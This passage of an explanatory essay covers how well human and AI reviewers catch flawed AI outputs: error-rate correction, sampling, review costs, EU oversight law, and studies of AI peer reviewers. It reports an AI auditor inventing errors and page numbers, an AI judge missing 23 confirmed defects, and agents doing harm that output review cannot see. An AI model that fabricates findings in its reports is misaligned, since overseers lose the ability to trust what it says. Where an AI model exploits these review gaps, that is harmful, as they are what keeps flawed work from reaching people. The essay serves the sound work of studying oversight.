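The correction can even produce a negative flaw rate, which is impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A negative result can mean that the flaw rate is close to zero or that the estimates of h and f are wrong. Planted errors that are too easy to spot would make the estimate of h too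 high and the corrected flaw rate too low.

### What finding nothing in 300 outputs shows

Suppose the manager checks a random sample of 300 summaries from a very large batch and finds no flaws. If the manager catches every flawed summary, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch is flawed. If the manager catches only half of them (an h of 50%), that limit doubles to 2%. With 2% of summaries flawed, each one sampled has a 1% chance of being both flawed and caught, so the chance of catching none in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

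If the 300 summaries are the whole batch, the employer can work out directly how many could be flawed. If four were, a manager who misses each flaw half the time would miss all four about 6% of the time, so finding none doesn't rule out four flawed summaries.

A manager's finding no flaws can also be a reason to doubt their measured hit rate (h). A manager with a false-alarm rate (f) of 2% should wrongly flag about six of 300 sound summaries, and has only about a 0.2% chance of flagging none. A manager who flagged nothing was therefore probably stricter about evidence, or less attentive, than when the employer measured their h and f. If their h were 10%, flagging nothing would be compatible with a flaw rate of 10%.

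*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case, in which an AI judge reported no defects in another AI's conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula can't recover the missed defects, because when none are reported it gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. An employer can guard against this by planting ten realistic errors among the 300 summaries. A manager who catches half of all errors would miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times.

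## How far can this kind of review serve as a check on AI systems?

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 summaries a day, 1% of them are flawed, and a company pays people to check every one. Like the manager in earlier examples, the reviewers flag 70% of flawed summaries and 10% of sound ones. They catch 70 of the day's 100 flawed summaries but also flag 990 sound ones, so only 6.6% of the summaries they flag are flawed. Of the summaries they pass, about 0.34% are flawed, compared with 1% before review.

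At five minutes per output, the review takes about 830 hours a day, enough to occupy 104 people reading for eight hours without a break. The reviewers find one flaw for about every 12 hours of reading.

### What a slower second check adds

Someone still has to review the 1,060 flagged summaries. Suppose specialists spend half an hour on each and reject 95% of the flawed ones and 1% of the sound ones.

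| | Review only | Review, then specialists | More suspicious review, then specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the reviewers accuse | 1,060 | 1,060 | 3,060 |
| Flawed summaries stopped | 70 | 67 | 86 |
| Sound summaries rejected | 990 | 10 | 30 |
| Flaw rate among released summaries | 0.34% | 0.34% | 0.15% |
| Hours per day | 833 | 1,363 | 2,363 |

The specialists save 980 sound summaries from being rewritten, and 87% of the final rejections are correct. But the specialists never see the 30 flawed summaries that the reviewers passed, so the flaw rate doesn't improve.

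To lower it without better reviewers, the company has to make the existing ones more suspicious. In the last column, they have the same sensitivity but a lower threshold, which raises their hit rate to 90% and their false accusation rate to 30%. This stops 19 more flaws a day and takes 1,000 more hours, about 53 hours for each extra flaw.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an escaped flaw does. Lijo suggests reporting the level of harm at which the decision would change, instead of assuming a level. Here, the plan with specialists is worthwhile only if an escaped flaw takes more than about 20 hours to fix, and the move to more suspicious reviewers only if it takes more than 53 hours. A wrong date in a newsletter falls below both thresholds, while a wrong dose in a patient's notes could be far above them.

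### Review as a required safeguard

European law treats human oversight as a separate safeguard. Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14 of the AI Act as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

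The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, supports human oversight but sets a high standard for it. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful only if the person's involvement improves decisions, and effective only if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes. It focuses on real-time oversight, because a person can then still intervene before an output takes effect.

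In the paper, the EDPS rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated as long as a person makes it. For example, police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS wants organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

Overseers also need the authority to disagree. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.

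By the EDPS's standard, the company's reviewers are effective because they stop 70 flaws that would otherwise have gone out. The standard doesn't determine whether the 30 flaws that still get through each day are acceptable. That depends on the harm they do, and when a law requires oversight without setting a target, the company or the courts have to decide.

### The argument that reviewing outputs is not enough

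Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors by looking only at its outputs. An agent takes many steps on its own, and some of the harm may never appear in the result. For example, it might write an accurate summary but delete a file along the way. A reviewer who checked the summary against the source report would find no errors and wouldn't know about the deleted file.

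They argue more broadly that overseeing an AI can make people worse at overseeing it. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and people who no longer do a task themselves lose the skills they need to notice when the AI does it badly. If developers then train the system on what users approved, careless approvals could make the next version worse.

Mitchell and colleagues still want people to oversee agents. They ask developers to build in pauses and displays that help people regain their grasp of what the agent is doing. They also ask employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep their skills in use.

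The position paper's evidence on lost skills comes from studies of many kinds of automation, some of which are preliminary. The claim about outputs has firmer support, because people who checked a web agent's answers caught only about half of the wrong ones. Output review therefore has some value as a check on agents, but it can miss many errors.

Sheer volume is the main problem for Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, which examines fields such as patent examination and peer review, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting cheap. Real review is possible only if

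V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L the reviewer time each one needs and C the reviewer time available. For the company, V × L is 833 hours a day. If it has only 200, its reviewers can read 2,400 summaries properly and will find about 17 of the 100 flaws. They could also read all 10,000 in 72 seconds each, but then nobody should expect them to catch 70%.

Some evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less for prior art and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

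Hiring helps less than one might expect if the load keeps growing. Suppose the company has just enough reviewers today and its load grows by a share g each year. Multiplying its capacity by k then buys

ln k / ln(1 + g)

years. At 30% growth, going from 104 reviewers to 208 buys 2.6 years. Even cutting the time per summary by 95%, to 15 seconds, with no loss of quality would buy only 11.4 years. Naito therefore proposes capping what enters review, using features that a computer can count, such as pages and references, so that nobody has to judge content to decide what to admit.

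The arithmetic is sound, but the proposal is untested. In Naito's simulation, which assumes growth rates, the proposal delays overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone. Most simulated cases lose that advantage if the effect on load fades within about six years. The argument also suits a patent office, which can't easily turn applicants away, better than a company that runs its own AI and can stop asking for summaries that nobody has time to check.

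### Review as a measurement

The company could use its reviewers to find out how often the system is wrong, instead of trying to stop each wrong summary. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, in which people look at many outputs together and then retrain or redesign the system.

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen summaries a day for 20 working days, and specialists recheck the ones they flag. If the specialists make no mistakes, they should confirm about 42 flaws. Dividing 42 by the reviewers' hit rate, and then by the 6,000 summaries read, gives an estimated flaw rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. This takes about 820 hours in total, slightly less than reading every summary from a single day.

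Lijo applies the same idea to the decision to stop checking an AI's work, since a company can find out whether the error rate is low enough only by auditing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below q, an auditor who misses nothing must check about 3/q randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. For Lijo's limit of 0.85%, that is about 352 outputs.

Reviewers with a hit rate of 70% would need to check about 500 outputs, or about 4,300 for a limit of 0.1%. The result also holds only for the kind of task the auditor checked, and a new version of the AI would need a new audit.

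Sampling does little to protect people from flawed summaries. In those 20 days the system would produce about 2,000 flawed summaries, and sampling would stop 42 of them. Naito points out that in fields where errors do severe harm, the number of failures matters most. If the flaw rate halves while the number of summaries triples, the harm grows by half even though the measurement improves. Measurement therefore suits systems whose individual errors are tolerable and whose owners will act on a bad result.

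### AI reviewers compared with people

AI could do the reading when human reviewers are short of time. Evidence for this comes from a medRxiv preprint of October 2026, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, by a team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. Geekweek, a Polish technology site, reports that the best model found 96% of the errors planted in papers about clinical trials, while human reviewers had found 27%.

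The 27% figure for humans comes from a 2008 study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* The researchers took three papers about clinical trials, planted nine major and five minor errors in each, and sent them to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29–33%, so the 27% probably includes the minor errors too.

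Rust's team gave the same task to 15 models, none of them specially trained to review medical papers.

| Reviewer | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers, 2008 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86% |
| Models with downloadable weights | 66–89% |

The 2008 papers could have been in a model's training data, so the team also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026 and cut off the models' internet access. Opus 5.5 found 99% of those errors. The average review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

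The scoring leaves a little room for doubt because it was done by two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, that come from Anthropic, which also makes the top-scoring model. They compared each review with a fixed answer key without knowing who had written it, according to Гоменюк (2026), *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, an article on the Russian science site N + 1.

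A bigger problem is that the people and the models had different tasks. Nobody told the 2008 reviewers that the papers contained planted errors or asked them to list every error. A reviewer who found one fatal flaw could recommend rejection and stop. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the comparison somewhat unfair because a model keeps looking for errors after finding a fatal one. The models can also apply standards for running trials that weren't yet common in 2008.

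No group of warned people reviewed the same papers, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain with a warning. Most of it probably would, because the warnings that helped people in other experiments helped only modestly, and programmers who knew that the automatic check on their code was incomplete still repaired only 39% of silent defects.

### False accusations by AI reviewers

The models also reported faults in 14–29% of the control cases, which had no planted errors. Some of those faults may be real. The most frequently reported fault was that a paper's results didn't support its conclusions, including in papers from leading medical journals.

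For a rough idea of what these rates would mean for the company, suppose an AI reviewer catches 96% of flawed summaries and wrongly flags 14% of sound ones. Each day it would miss only four flawed summaries, and the flaw rate among the summaries it passed would fall to about 0.05%. But it would also flag 1,386 sound summaries, and the specialists would need 741 hours to recheck everything it flagged, at half an hour per summary. If it wrongly flagged 29% of sound summaries, they would need 1,484 hours, more than the 1,363 that people need to do both steps without AI.

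Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, examined false accusations more closely. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then gave 12 AI reviewers both the altered and the unaltered versions. For most of the reviewers, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false.

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only 2.8% of the flags were clearly false. That figure is the share of flags that were wrong, so it isn't comparable with the 14–29%, which is the share of sound papers that got a flag. If one real problem makes a paper flawed, the set may have contained hardly any sound papers.

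The reliability of a flag depended heavily on its subject. Flags about mathematics were clearly false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general issues such as contradictions between methods and results. An employer could use these figures to decide which flags a specialist should see. The figures are provisional, though, because other AI models judged most of the flags, and a human checked the scoring of detected errors for only one paper.

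Detection varied just as much. With the same one-sentence instruction, one model found 12% of the planted errors in astrophysics and another found 61%. Longer instructions helped the weaker models most. One AI agent could download the papers a text cited but never did, and it found 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 47%. Access to the evidence was not enough for the agent, or for the people who had the accounting rules on their screens.

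### Pooling AI reviewers, and the errors they all miss

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of the 100 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from using different models.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures, and no system flagged their absence. Without those statements, a careful reader would want to know whether the researchers had tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

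Litvak didn't measure false accusations, but the number of comments gives some idea of the work involved in checking them. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. The 11 systems in the main comparison made 3,641, or 364 per paper, to find about nine planted errors in each. Someone would have to sort through these comments, since many must be duplicates and others may be correct criticisms of the original papers.

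AI reviewers can also fail while appearing to succeed. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, the model whose detection collapsed at 48 documents found only four of the 144 planted errors at that batch size. It filled its reports with errors that weren't in any document, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", and supplied page numbers for them. The planted errors included similarly absurd phrases, so the model seems to have imitated the kind of error it was supposed to find.

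The 48 documents came in six batches of eight, and the same model found 15 of 21 planted errors in a batch of seven. One extra document can hardly explain such a drop, so failed downloads are a more likely cause than batch size. Whatever the cause, a simple text search would have exposed every invented quotation. An employer can require AI reviewers to quote the passage they object to and have a computer check that it appears in the document.

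### What is left for people to do

Naito objects that an AI reviewer is itself unreliable, so someone has to verify it, and that a person who signs off on its word certifies work that nobody has reviewed. Human reviewers miss flaws too. Trust in either should depend on whether anyone has measured the reviewer's hit rate and false accusation rate, which people can do for an AI just as they can for a person.

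People also have to check whether the outputs an AI reviewer flags are flawed. At a flaw rate of 1%, even the AI reviewer that misses only four flaws is wrong in more than nine out of ten flags, so a company that rewrote everything it flagged would waste most of the effort. They must also deal with omissions, and can give the AI a list of what a complete summary has to contain.

Rust said on social media that he no longer intends to review papers without AI, and he argues that leaving the review of medical papers to people alone is becoming dangerous and unethical. He wants human reviewers to concentrate on a paper's novelty and its place in wider research. Гоменюк is more cautious and compares the models to a spell-checker, because an error in how a paper describes a trial doesn't prove that the trial went wrong.

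AI may soon take over even wider judgments. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared 134 reviews that paid academics wrote of draft papers with Claude Opus's reviews of the same drafts. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs and preferred the AI's review 87% of the time. An AI judge rated the AI's reviews higher on average in all seven areas, including theory and framing. However, the editors judged how good the reviews were, and a persuasive review can still contain false accusations. King also asks whether AI companies should decide what counts as good science.

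### A real batch: OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Natalya Samoilova reports in N + 1 that the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results in 17 branches of mathematics. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The batch therefore contains the problems on which the model had results to show, so its flaw rate is weak evidence about the model's work as a whole.

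The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. That is 0.4% of the 722, but it covers only withdrawals within a day, so it doesn't estimate the flaw rate. The three withdrawals may not represent separate errors, because related manuscripts can share a mistake. Someone who treated all 722 as independent would misjudge how flaws cluster.

Readers could learn almost nothing about the other manuscripts from the withdrawal, because a batch that large would almost certainly contain an error even if only 1% of manuscripts were flawed.

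The manuscripts differ greatly in how much human review they need. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. One of these proofs shows that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Lean, a language for writing such proofs, checks every step, so a wrong sign that broke the argument would make the check fail. For these manuscripts, a person only has to confirm that the statement in the code matches the manuscript's claim.

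That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts for mathematicians to read. If 2% of them were wrong, about eight would be flawed. A reader who spent one working day on each manuscript would need more than a year and a half to read all 400. Converting more of the proofs into checkable code would probably be a better use of that time.

### When warned batch review works as a check

Reviewers can catch a flaw only if they can recognise it from the evidence at hand. People caught most of the simple errors in the company emissions figures but missed most breaches of the accounting rules. A warning can't help viewers identify a deepfake if they see nothing wrong with it.

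There must also be enough time for a real check. The patent examiners with fewer hours per application became more lenient.

A warning should be true of the batch it comes with, because warnings can make people doubt sound material, as one did with the genuine clip of Mitt Romney. Reviewers also learn much more from "at least one is flawed" when the batch is small.

When flaws are rare, somebody has to recheck the flagged outputs before acting on them. Of the 1,060 summaries the company's reviewers flag, 990 are sound. After specialists recheck the flagged summaries, only ten sound ones are rejected.

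The employer needs to know the reviewers' hit rate and false accusation rate on realistic flaws. Airport screeners were worse at detecting smuggled items than planted threats, so easy tests would make the check look better than it is.

Finally, the outputs must not take effect until the review is over, and the reviewer needs the power to stop them. Reviewing a summary won't restore a file that an agent has already deleted. The advisers to the English exams regulator had no power to change the algorithm that produced the grades.
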